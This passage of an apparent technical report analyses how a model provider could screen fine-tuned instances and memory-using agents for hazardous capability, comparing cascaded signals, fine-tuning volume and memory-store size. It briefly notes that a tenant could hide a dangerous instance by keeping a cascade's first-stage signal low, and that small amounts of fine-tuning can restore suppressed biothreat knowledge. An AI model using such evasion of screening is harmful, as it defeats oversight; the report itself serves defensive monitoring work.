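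In practice the provider runs out of money first, but it can still calculate what a larger budget would buy. Under the normal model with ρ = 0.8, increasing the number of tests from 300 to 500 finds about 1.4 more hazardous instances, at about $2.8 million per additional instance found. At ρ = 0.5, the same 200 extra tests find about 2.1 more, at $1.9 million per instance. They find more with the weaker signal because it left more hazardous instances below the first threshold. A provider with a mediocre signal may therefore have a stronger case for more full tests than one with a good signal. A provider that could afford the extra tests but declines them is in effect setting L below the cost per additional instance found.

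L is hard to estimate, and people will disagree about it by a factor of a hundred or more. Still, the calculation requires a provider to state how much harm it is prepared to risk, while picking a round number as the threshold does not.

### Combining two signals

Suppose a provider has two signals with independent errors, each with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The provider can flag an instance when either signal is high or only when both are.

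| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Hazardous instances flagged | Harmless instances flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 95% | 16 | 499 |
| Either signal | 96% | 90.25% | 19.2 | 973 |
| Both signals | 64% | 99.75% | 12.8 | 25 |

The "either" rule misses a hazardous instance only if both signals miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but it flags about 992 instances. A provider that could test only 300 of these, chosen at random, would find about 6 hazardous ones, fewer than the 9 it would find by testing 300 random instances flagged by a single signal. A better plan is to test all 38 or so instances that both signals flag, then use the remaining tests on instances that only one signal flags, which would find about 15 hazardous ones.

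The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that the two signals err independently. Suppose that 2 of the 20 hazardous instances learned through memory, and that neither signal can catch them because both measure only the weights. Each signal can still have 80 percent sensitivity overall by catching eight-ninths of the other 18, but the "either" rule's sensitivity falls from 96 percent to 89. If 4 of the 20 are invisible to both signals, the rule's sensitivity is 80 percent, and the second signal adds only false alarms. Shared blind spots do less harm under the "both" rule, because the signals then tend to miss the same instances rather than different ones. The danger under that rule is shared false alarms, such as when a tenant's unusual but harmless training data raises both signals.

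Running the same signal twice is an inexpensive way to get two readings. Bekmetjev and colleagues found that, for the same money, repeating an imperfect test often estimates how common a disease is more precisely than adding a perfect one. They assumed that one wrong result doesn't make a second wrong result for the same person more likely. That may hold for random noise in a short benchmark, but it won't hold for a measurement of the weights, because repeating it gives the same result, right or wrong.

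The provider can also fit a score that estimates the probability of hazard from both signals' exact values, instead of counting flags. If the estimate is accurate, no other rule using these two signals catches more hazardous instances for the same number of false alarms. The benefit again depends on how much the signals overlap. In the normal model, if two signals each correlate at 0.5 with the full test and agree with each other only because both track the gain, their combined score correlates with the test at 0.63. If the two signals correlate at 0.8 with each other, the score reaches only 0.53. Reaching 0.79 would take five signals, even with the smaller overlap. Fitting the score also requires examples of hazardous instances, and a fleet that contains only 20, most not yet found, provides very few.

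### Cascades from cheap to expensive

A cascade runs the cheapest signal on every instance and a more expensive one only on those that the first signal flags. Suppose a $10 signal has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. It flags 2,015 of the 10,000 instances, 19 of them hazardous. A $200 benchmark with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 86 percent then reduces these to about 296, including 17 hazardous ones if the two stages err independently. The two stages cost about $500,000, compared with $2 million for running the benchmark on every instance. The remaining instances fit within the provider's budget for full tests.

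Anthropic has measured a cascade on a related problem, that of detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used cheap detectors to filter prompts and passed the suspicious ones to a classifier built on their largest model. They calculated the cost as

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

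where f is the share of harmless prompts that pass the first stage. They ignored the harmful prompts because these make up a negligible share of real traffic. One of the detectors was a probe on activations that the model computes anyway, to which they assigned an illustrative cost of 0.1 percent of the large classifier's. If 5 percent of harmless prompts reach the second stage, the cascade costs 5.1 percent as much as running the large classifier on everything.

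The two best first stages were this probe and a version of the large model with only its final layer retrained. Both cut computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. The probe scored each token, took a running average and kept the highest value. Another probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier because it averaged the activations over the whole prompt, which diluted short dangerous passages. Anthropic's effective-compute trigger averaged over many fields, so it could similarly dilute a gain in one of them.

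At some settings the cascade was slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first stage removes more of the classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. They also measured performance at false-alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, the range that matters for a rare hazard. A provider with 300 tests for 10,000 instances can handle a rate of just under 3 percent, which is within that range. An ordinary AUC mostly reflects performance at higher rates, which would flag more instances than the provider could test.

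The result is only indirect evidence for screening a fleet, because Cunningham and colleagues classified requests, not changes in a model's ability. They also tested about 6,500 harmful prompts, far more examples than a provider will have of hazardous instances. Some of the prompts came from attackers who didn't know about these detectors. In a cascade, the strong second stage never checks anything that the weak first stage misses, so a tenant who wanted to hide a dangerous instance would only have to keep the first-stage signal low.

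Cases that the first stage misses are also lost for good when nobody is trying to evade it. A field study, *The validation of a three-stage screening methodology for detecting active convulsive epilepsy*, compared a cascade with a clinical survey of 4,442 people, 35 of whom had active convulsive epilepsy. The first stage caught 20 of the 35 and raised 101 false alarms. The second stage cut the false alarms to 6 but lost two more true cases, and the third removed the remaining false alarms but lost one more. The first stage accounted for 15 of the 18 cases that the full cascade missed. A provider building a cascade should therefore set a low threshold for the first stage and leave the later, more expensive stages to remove most of the false alarms.

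## Does the amount of fine-tuning predict how much capability a model gains?

The amount of fine-tuning is probably the easiest signal for a provider to obtain, because a provider that hosts the training has already recorded most of it. It also makes intuitive sense, since an instance trained on 100 million tokens has had more chance to learn something dangerous than one trained on 10,000. Researchers have found regular curves relating the amount of fine-tuning to improvement on a single task with a single source of data, but the amount predicts improvement much less reliably across a fleet with many tasks and sources.

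### Six ways to count

The biotechnology company trained its instance on 50 million tokens of laboratory protocols. Suppose these tokens form 25,000 examples, and the company goes through them twice in batches of 16 to train a rank-16 adapter on a model with 8 billion weights.

| Measure | What it counts | Value for this instance |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Items in the training data | 25,000 |
| Tokens | Length of the data, or length times passes | 50 million, or 100 million |
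| Gradient steps | Updates to the weights | 3,125 |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations | about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Adapter rank | Width of the added grids of numbers | 16 |
| Elapsed time | Hours from start to finish | depends on the hardware |

Logging these measures takes almost no computation. On datasets of 2,500 to 5,000 examples, *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) took less than 0.1 minutes to count the examples and 0.1 to 0.2 minutes to measure their length in tokens, without a GPU. At 0.3 minutes per instance, the provider could take both measurements across its whole fleet in 50 hours of CPU time. The other four measures are in the training job's settings and logs. If a tenant trained an adapter elsewhere and uploaded it, however, the provider can read the rank from the file but has to rely on the tenant to report the rest.

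Measures of the amount of fine-tuning can disagree by large factors. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared four datasets with the same number of examples and passes, but the number of tokens per example that the model trained on still differed by a factor of about 20. Token counts also depend on which tokens are included. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used one training set of science questions that average 266 tokens each and have one-token answers. If training scores only the answers, as is common, counting all the tokens gives a total more than 250 times larger than counting only the scored ones.

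The number of training examples and the number of training steps also measure different things. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) trained models on small and large samples of the same data for an equal number of steps, and the models ended up with similar linguistic knowledge. Most of the apparent effect of dataset size came from the number of steps.

The compute used for fine-tuning depends on the method. Full fine-tuning of an N × N weight matrix takes 3N² multiplications per token, while a LoRA adapter of rank R takes 2N² + 6NR, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). With N = 4,096 and R = 16, the adapter uses about 67 percent as much compute on the same data. A provider that ranked instances by compute would therefore place the fully fine-tuned one higher even if both had learned the same amount. Training time is a worse measure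 because it also depends on the hardware, and time since the last test has the same weaknesses as the calendar triggers that developers have used.

### Curves that hold within one task

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from quantities such as its size or its training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted one to models of 1 to 16 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned for translation and summarisation on as few as 8,000 examples and as many as 25 million:

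loss = A/D^β + E

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on, D is the number of examples, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The values of A, β and E come from the fit. If β is 0.2, ten times as much data cuts the loss above E by about 37 percent, and 32 times as much data halves it.

A second version adds another factor, X, such as the size of the model:

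loss = A/(X^α × D^β) + E

When X was the rank of a LoRA adapter, which ranged from 4 to 128, α was far below 0.01, so doubling the rank removed less than 1 percent of the loss above E. In English–German translation, a higher rank sometimes made the result worse.

Thinking Machines varied the rank from 1 to 512 and found that loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters departed from this trend only when they ran out of capacity, which explains why rank matters so little. Earlier research estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. The biotechnology company's 50 million tokens would therefore need no more than 25 million weights. On an 8-billion-parameter model, each unit of rank adds about 3 million weights, so rank 9 would be enough and the extra capacity at rank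 64 would go unused. The rank limits how much an instance can have memorised, but does not show whether it has memorised anything.

The adapter's capacity limit matters for very large datasets. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-response pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens in the other. Thinking Machines cites this work for the view that LoRA performs worse than full fine-tuning when a dataset exceeds what the adapter can store. Zhang and colleagues found that β was often much higher for full fine-tuning than for LoRA, so the same extra data produced a larger improvement with full fine-tuning.

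Researchers have fitted similar curves relating error to compute. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) uses error = κC^(−β) + E∞, where C is the compute, κ and β come from the fit, and E∞ is the error that remains however much compute is used. But *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which studies models that search documents, points out that the existing laws in its field assume a model sees each example only once. Fine-tuning usually repeats examples, so these laws can't predict when a model will start to overfit, getting better on its training data but worse on other data.

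These laws don't transfer from one tenant to another because A, β and E depend on the data, and Zhang and colleagues refitted them for each task. If one tenant has ten times as many tokens as another, a provider can't place the two on a single curve without measuring each tenant's constants, which would take several training runs per tenant. The loss is also measured on text like the training data. A curve fitted to the law firm's contracts predicts how well its instance will handle more contracts, while the full test covers viruses or intrusions.

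Scores on individual tests are less regular than loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) looks mostly at the scaling of models in general, not fine-tuning. Across its 66 tasks, some scores rose steadily with scale, while others levelled off or fell. Fitting a standard S-shaped curve to each task gave an average error of 3.56 percentage points, compared with 1.99 for a neural network that assumed no particular curve.

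### Hazardous knowledge by the dose

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on hazardous capability, because it tested models as they were fine-tuned on increasing amounts of text related to biological threats. The researchers first trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on the full data and others on data from which they had removed documents on dangerous biology. They then fine-tuned each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers related to such threats, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. This took about 17 hours on two H200 processors.

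The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, for more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Earlier studies had undone that kind of suppression within several hundred steps, or roughly ten million tokens at this batch size. The amount of fine-tuning needed to produce dangerous knowledge therefore depended heavily on whether the model already had that knowledge in some hidden form.

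The content of the fine-tuning data mattered as much as the amount. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings, so token and step counts would be the same for all of these runs. The filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change. But models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly lost their protection, although the articles had nothing to do with weapons.

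Instances in a fleet with one base model all start with the same capabilities, which makes the amount of fine-tuning a more useful signal. But how much the base model already knows varies by hazard. It may know a lot of virology that it refuses to discuss, and nothing about a particular unpublished laboratory method. A small amount of fine-tuning could get it to discuss the virology, but it could learn the method only if the training data included it.

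Test scores can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, and found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, while random guessing scores 25 percent. They therefore kept 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone. They also trained models on biology documents they had deliberately filled with errors, and scores often rose. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. A provider that saw scores rise with the amount of fine-tuning could mistake the same effect for a capability gain.

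These models were small by 2026 standards, each had four fine-tuning runs, and a multiple-choice test covers only part of what a full test measures. The curves also come from one body of threat-related text. They can show how one instance might change as it trains on more of that text, which is a different task from ranking thousands of instances trained on different data.

### Why equal volumes give unequal gains

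Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on several harmless datasets, four of which had answers that a program could check. The models were Meta's Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen with 4 and 8 billion. The table gives each model's best gain in accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Examples | Answer tokens | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
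|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 2,201 | 2,200 | 49 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,473 | 2.2 million | 26 | 23 | 15 | 32 |
| Science10k (science reasoning) | 8,500 | 2.9 million | 29 | 26 | 46 | 54 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 9,064 | 40,000 | 45 | 19 | 3 | 4 |

BoolQ has the most examples and gave both Qwen models their smallest gain. Ranking the datasets by number of answer tokens exactly matches the order of gains for the larger Llama but nearly reverses it for the smaller one. This comparison is slightly biased against volume as a predictor, because each gain comes from a different test and some models started close to the maximum score. A provider would use the same hazard tests on every instance, but most tenants' data will have nothing to do with those tests, so total volume will be less relevant than it is here.

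The smaller Llama gained 49 points on ARC from about 2,200 one-token answers. Before training, it scored 19 percent, which is worse than guessing on questions that mostly have four options, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the required format. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities a model already has, and that further training can revive hidden abilities with few examples. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) identifies tasks that need only a small number of fine-tuning examples, using a statistic that can be computed from as few as eight examples.

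Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward, makes token counts even harder to compare. Thinking Machines estimates that a model takes in about a thousandth as much information per token this way as it does from training on written answers, because an attempt of several thousand tokens yields a single reward. A model can still become noticeably more capable from very little information. One of Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments supplied at most 320,000 bits, and in a larger one the models learned to backtrack and check their own work.

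The kind of data often matters more than its quantity. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the choice of dataset explained 69 to 88 percent of the variation in how much the loss improved, while batch size and learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) each explained at most 7 percent. All the datasets had the same number of examples, so this is strong evidence against using the number of examples to predict gains. It is weaker evidence against using the number of tokens, because the datasets differed greatly in length. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) compares sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples. Larger sets generally produced better models, but some smaller, more varied sets beat larger, more repetitive ones.

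Gains also level off as the amount of training data grows. *SFT-TA* (2025) trained models to find themes in text, using between 100 and 900 examples. Most of the improvement came between 100 and 300 examples, and more data after that mainly made the results more consistent between runs. Ranking instances by data volume would therefore put one trained on 900 examples above one trained on 300, although the two might be about equally capable.

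Long training can damage a model. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, a model trained on pairs of questions scored 73 on detecting swapped words after a shorter run, but 54 after a longer one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after training on ARC or BoolQ, some models answered questions about dangerous topics with a single letter or word. An automated judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. For the smaller Qwen model trained on ARC, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 27 to 49 percent, partly because the model had become less able to write coherent text. On an open-ended hazard test, the same damage could hide knowledge that the model still has. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety, or rewriting the questions to match the training format.

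Vishnubhotla and colleagues also criticise how researchers choose training settings. Two widely cited studies of safe fine-tuning used different adapter ranks, learning rates, numbers of passes and safety judges, which makes their results hard to compare. Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing settings by accuracy on the task, as a customer would. In their runs, harmfulness usually rose during the first two passes and fell later, while accuracy kept improving. A study that stopped after two passes could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the effect of the amount of fine-tuning from one that stopped after five. A provider that trains its own instances for a validation sample should likewise stop training when its tenants would.

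### What early loss and gradients add

*TuneAhead* tests how well a program can predict the result of fine-tuning from measurements that take little compute. Luo, Long and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with LoRA, on datasets of 500 to 25,000 examples. They varied the datasets' subject matter and corrupted up to 20 percent of the labels. The program predicted each model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects.

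It used 14 descriptions of the data, including the number of examples, the share of near-duplicates, and how improbable the text was under the base model. It also used ten measurements taken mainly from the first 100 training steps, such as how smoothly the loss fell and whether successive gradients (which set the direction of each update) pointed in similar directions.

| Measurements used | Typical error on 370 held-out runs |
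|---|---|
| How surprising the base model finds the text | 6.58 points |
| All 14 descriptions of the data | 3.50 points |
| Ten measurements from early training | 3.38 points |
| Both groups together | 1.47 points |

Luo, Long and colleagues report no result for dataset size alone, so their study can't be used to tell how much size explains. Their predictions depended most on how smooth the loss was and how little it rose when they perturbed the weights. Among the measures of the data, they single out unusual examples and near-duplicates as the strongest signs of a poor result. Duplicates make dataset size a misleading measure because they increase it without adding information.

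These results may overstate how useful the program would be as a screen. Only 44 percent of the held-out runs scored above 50 on MMLU, and the failed run described in detail scored 20, below the 25 expected from guessing. Much of the program's success may therefore have come from separating damaged models from sound ones, whereas a hazard screen has to separate large gains from small ones. Although its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.99, the program was also worse at identifying the best models. It caught 96 percent of the runs that scored above 50, but only 84 percent of the few that scored above 70.

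Early training records would still be worth keeping, since a provider that hosts the training can log losses and gradients at almost no extra cost. The provider would need full-test results for many instances of its own base model to turn those records into a prediction. TuneAhead's error rose to 5.02 points with a different model, Llama-3-8B, and a smaller collection of 400 runs. At $20,000 per full test, 400 results would cost $8 million, and the provider's annual budget covers only 300 tests. Luo, Long and colleagues also warn against using TuneAhead as a safety filter, because it doesn't assess what a model is for.

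A companion paper considers how far such predictions can go. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the error of the best possible prediction into two parts:

error after c training steps ≈ floor + K × c^(−α)

Watching the entire training run does not remove the floor. The second part shrinks as training proceeds, at a rate set by α. It shrinks almost immediately for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, so descriptions of the data are enough to predict the gain. It shrinks slowly for GSM8K math problems, because models may make no visible progress for a long time and then improve. For tasks with very noisy labels, the floor is high and nothing improves the prediction much.

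Planning an intrusion seems closer to multi-step mathematics than to classifying reviews, which is another reason to doubt that the amount of fine-tuning alone could predict how much a model improves at it. A provider has an advantage over these forecasters because it screens instances after training, when it can use the whole record and only the floor limits it. How high that floor is for a hazard test is unknown.

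### Ranking instances or skipping some

The amount of fine-tuning can help rank instances that share a base model, a training method and a source of data. For example, if the biotechnology company keeps several versions of its instance, trained on growing amounts of the same protocols, the provider could reasonably test the latest version first. But it should not use its 300 full tests on the 300 largest training jobs in the fleet, because those may simply belong to tenants with a lot of contracts or customer emails.

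Counting only the text relevant to a capability would be a better measure of the amount of fine-tuning. To filter their training data, O'Brien and colleagues first searched for keywords, then passed documents with at least two matches to a small classifier. About 92 percent of the documents had too few matches to need the classifier, and the whole process used less than 1 percent of the compute for training. A provider could run a similar filter on its tenants' data and log the number of tokens about dangerous biology. It would need permission to scan the data, and a filter for cyberattacks would be harder to build because ordinary programming teaches many of the same skills. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether such a count predicts how much capability an instance gains.

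The provider might also want to skip the full test when the amount of fine-tuning is below some minimum. The evidence suggests that this minimum would have to be very low. A few hundred steps can restore suppressed knowledge, and a few hundred examples can produce most of the gain on a narrow task. Even new knowledge need not take much text. A detailed laboratory procedure can fit in 10,000 tokens, although a model may need to train on it more than once to learn it.

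Checking a proposed floor would also require many full tests. Suppose 3,000 instances fall below it, and the provider fully tests a random 300 and finds none hazardous. The provider could then be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 percent of the group are hazardous, which allows for nearly 30 hazardous instances. The safest floor is no fine-tuning at all, and even that works only for instances without access to new information. With no further training, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

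## Does the amount of stored memory predict how much capability an agent gains?

An instance can become more capable without training if it keeps notes that a memory store later adds to its prompt. A provider can easily measure how much text is stored, but in several experiments the first entries produced most of the gain, and later ones added little or made the agent worse.

### How an agent learns with fixed weights

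A model's output depends on its weights and its context, the text available to it when it answers. Memory changes only the context. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical memory cycle for an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. When a task arrives, the software finds the most similar past task and copies the notes about it into the context. After the attempt, a model judges whether the agent succeeded and writes up to three notes on what worked or went wrong, which the software adds to the store.

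Entries take several forms. The biotechnology company's instance might store a fact (the storage temperature of a reagent), a worked solution (the record of a successful experiment), a strategy (check for contamination before repeating a failed step) or code it can run again.

A single stored program can greatly raise an agent's score. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers arithmetically, using each once, to make 24. Given 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Without memory, GPT-4o mostly did the arithmetic by hand and solved 10 percent. Early in the run with memory, it wrote and stored a short program that tries every combination. It reused this program on later puzzles and solved 99 percent overall. With the same instructions about running code but an empty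 memory, it solved 19 percent, so essentially one stored program accounts for a gain of 80 points.

GPT-4o could already write that program, so here memory made an existing ability dependable. Memory can also bring in outside information. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights received verdicts and corrections after its attempts, and remembering them let it solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

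### What a provider can count

Suppose the biotechnology company's instance has built up 2,000 entries.

| Measure | What it counts | Value for this instance |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | Items in the store | 2,000 |
| Tokens | Total length of the items | 300,000 |
| Retrieval rate | Share of entries that reached the context in the past month | 8% |
| Reusable procedures | Entries with steps or code that apply to more than one task | 120 |
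| Hazardous share | Entries about hazardous domains | 3% |

The memory software can log the first three automatically. For the other two, a person or a model has to read the entries.

Entry counts are comparable only within one memory system. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) compares 13 systems, counting a single rule as an entry in some and the full record of a task in others. Token counts also vary with the method and the task. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system whose contexts range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens across tasks. The system uses fewer tokens than earlier methods and performs better.

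The number of tasks an instance has completed can also be misleading, because several instances may share a memory store. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents that pooled their experience reached a 62 percent success rate after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500. A provider should measure everything an instance can read, including notes from the same tenant's other instances.

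The number of hazardous entries in a store is a better measure than their share of it. Ten entries on enhancing a pathogen make up 10 percent of a store of 100 and 0.1 percent of a store of 10,000, but they may be just as useful to an attacker in either.

### Rises, plateaus and falls

Evaluators test how an agent's performance changes with experience by giving it a stream of tasks and letting it update its memory as it goes. *StreamBench* (2024) was an early benchmark of this kind, and *Evo-Memory* (2025) extended the approach to streams that include mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions.

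Memory often helps. On 684 web-browsing tasks, Ouyang and colleagues' system raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent, and two stronger or comparable models gained 7.2 and 4.6 points. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) compares 13 agents that had no experience of a simulated island with 13 otherwise identical agents that had spent 30 hours exploring it. On one building task, 62 percent of the experienced agents made more than two towers, against 15 percent of the newcomers. But the benefit was uneven, and two experienced agents' tallest towers were shorter than the tallest tower of any newcomer.

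In other work, the benefit of storing more memory levels off almost immediately. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) varies the number of stored records from 0 to 99. Turning memory on improved the agents' plans by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but adding more records made little difference, and the 10 to 25 most recent tasks were enough.

The clearest evidence that performance rises and then falls as memory accumulates comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. In a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded on 64 percent of tasks when its memory drew on 8 examples but on 20 percent when it drew on 128, the same as with no memory. They also gave four strong models full control over their memory while the models worked through a stream of visual puzzles. The table gives the models' accuracy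 in percent.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point. Zhang and colleagues also found declines in seven published memory systems. One was the method from *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), in which a model keeps revising a playbook of advice. In a separate comparison, this method raised GPT-5.4-mini from 54 to 79 percent on simulated household tasks but left it at 52 percent on tasks involving everyday apps.

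Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Most of it came from rewriting the notes. Each time a model condensed its notes, it could lose details or turn a lesson that applied to one kind of task into a general rule. On the puzzles, an agent that rewrote its notes after every task ended at 43 percent. One that could add and delete notes but not edit them reached 64 percent, and one that kept the raw records reached 77 percent. All three had seen the same tasks in the same order, so the amount of experience would not have predicted these differences.

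Gupta and colleagues come closest to testing memory size as a signal. They used 805 saved memory stores from these experiments to predict whether an agent would soon do worse than it would without memory. The number of entries predicted this with an AUC of about 0.64 to 0.67, which may overstate its value. In a follow-up, store size combined with position in the task stream scored 0.633, and still scored 0.624 when outcomes were shuffled within each run. Most of the apparent predictive power therefore came from differences between runs, such as which memory system the agent used. The test is only indirect evidence for a provider because it concerned decline rather than gain, but it gives no reason to expect the number of entries to predict gain well.

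In the same study, agents with size limits on their memory had roughly stable success rates over 5,000 crafting tasks. Another agent copied its whole store into every prompt, and its success rate fell to zero when the store outgrew the model's limit of 272,000 tokens. A provider ranking instances by memory size would have tested this agent first, because its store had 9,677 entries by the end.

### Why a larger store may add nothing

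Some entries repeat what the store already contains. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) tests an older model, GPT-3.5, on household tasks with different numbers of stored experiences. The model succeeded on 44.4 percent of tasks with no stored experiences, 46.8 percent with 20, 43.2 percent with 30 and 48.0 percent with 50. The dip at 30 came from a cluster of similar tasks. The software retrieved only two entries at a time, and these tended to be near-copies of each other. Retrieving a different number of entries restored the score to 46.8 percent.

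An entry also has no effect if the agent never sees it. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a store of 675 entries from which the software retrieved five. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) finds that performance drops substantially when agents have to pick out the useful instructions themselves. Evaluators made this harder by adding distracting instructions. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) describes a way to isolate the problem, in which evaluators keep the relevant records fixed and add only irrelevant ones.

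A high retrieval rate is not necessarily good either. Ouyang and colleagues' agent succeeded on 39.0 percent of web shopping tasks with no retrieved experiences, 49.7 percent with one and 44.4 percent with four. The extra experiences may have conflicted or distracted the agent.

Entries can also be wrong or out of date. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) finds that agents tend to follow the experiences they retrieve, so a stored mistake spreads to later tasks. Selecting which entries to add and deleting bad ones improved performance by 10 points on average across three agents. Zhang and colleagues improved their shopping agent by removing one workflow that had kept it clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything. In both cases a smaller store made the agent more capable. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that merging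 entries into a medium-sized store works better than keeping all of them, though merging too many removes essential information.

Entries vary greatly in value, as the Game of 24 program shows. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of "skills", which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Pass rates rose 18 points on tasks with one skill, 19 on tasks with two or three, and only 10 on tasks with four or more. Because these groups contain different tasks, some of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the number of skills. When agents wrote their own skills, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with none, so the gains from human-written skills may not carry over to the notes an instance collects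 by itself.

The same memory can help one model and hurt another. *REM* (2026) found that notes on past repairs raised the success rates of three weaker coding models by 1 to 4 points but lowered Claude Opus 4.8's from 47.5 to 39.4 percent. The paper ran each model only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. In a fleet with one base model, this matters mainly when the provider upgrades that model, because every tenant's existing notes could then have a different effect.

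### Evidence on hazardous capability

No study seems to have measured hazardous capability at different memory sizes. The closest studies compare agents with and without some form of memory, and they are in cybersecurity rather than biology.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) adds components one at a time to an agent that breaks into test systems. Adding memory raised the agent's score on one benchmark from 77 to 85, and the number of machines it took over in a practice network from three to four. That memory kept track of stolen passwords and other details during one attack, so the result is weak evidence about an instance that has collected lessons over two years.

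*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is a little closer, because it carries lessons from a failed attempt at a security task into a fresh attempt. The lessons improved results, while agents that retried without them overwhelmingly failed again. Li and colleagues' skills raised the pass rate on seven cybersecurity tasks from 29.5 to 48.4 percent, and on one intrusion-detection task from zero to 81.5 percent. Intrusion detection is defensive work, but the result suggests that a few pages of instructions can greatly improve an agent's performance in cybersecurity.

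### Counting, reading and switching memory off

Counting stored memories is useful mainly for finding instances with little or no memory. If the store is empty and the weights are unchanged, memory can't have added any capability. Setting a minimum count above zero is risky, because one stored program was enough to transform GPT-4o's results on a puzzle.

Reading the entries gives the provider more relevant information. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) uses a model to score each stored skill from 1 to 5 for unsafe content, and treats a score of 3 or more as unsafe. *SkillHarness* (2026) has people check skills against safety rules and reports the share that break them. Both measure whether a skill encourages harmful behaviour, so a provider would need to ask instead whether an entry would help someone carry out a dangerous task.

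Classifying 10,000 memory stores of 300,000 tokens each would cost only about $300 if a small model reads text at $0.10 per million tokens. As with a filter on training data, the provider would need tenants' permission and could miss general skills, such as a stored method for debugging unfamiliar software.

The most direct measurement is to run the same tasks with memory on and off:

memory gain = score with memory on − score with memory off

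*DelegateEval* (2026) recommends testing an agent on independent tasks before and after an update, to avoid "mistaking a larger memory for a more capable agent". *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) specifies that everything else must stay the same, including the model, the tools and the computing budget.

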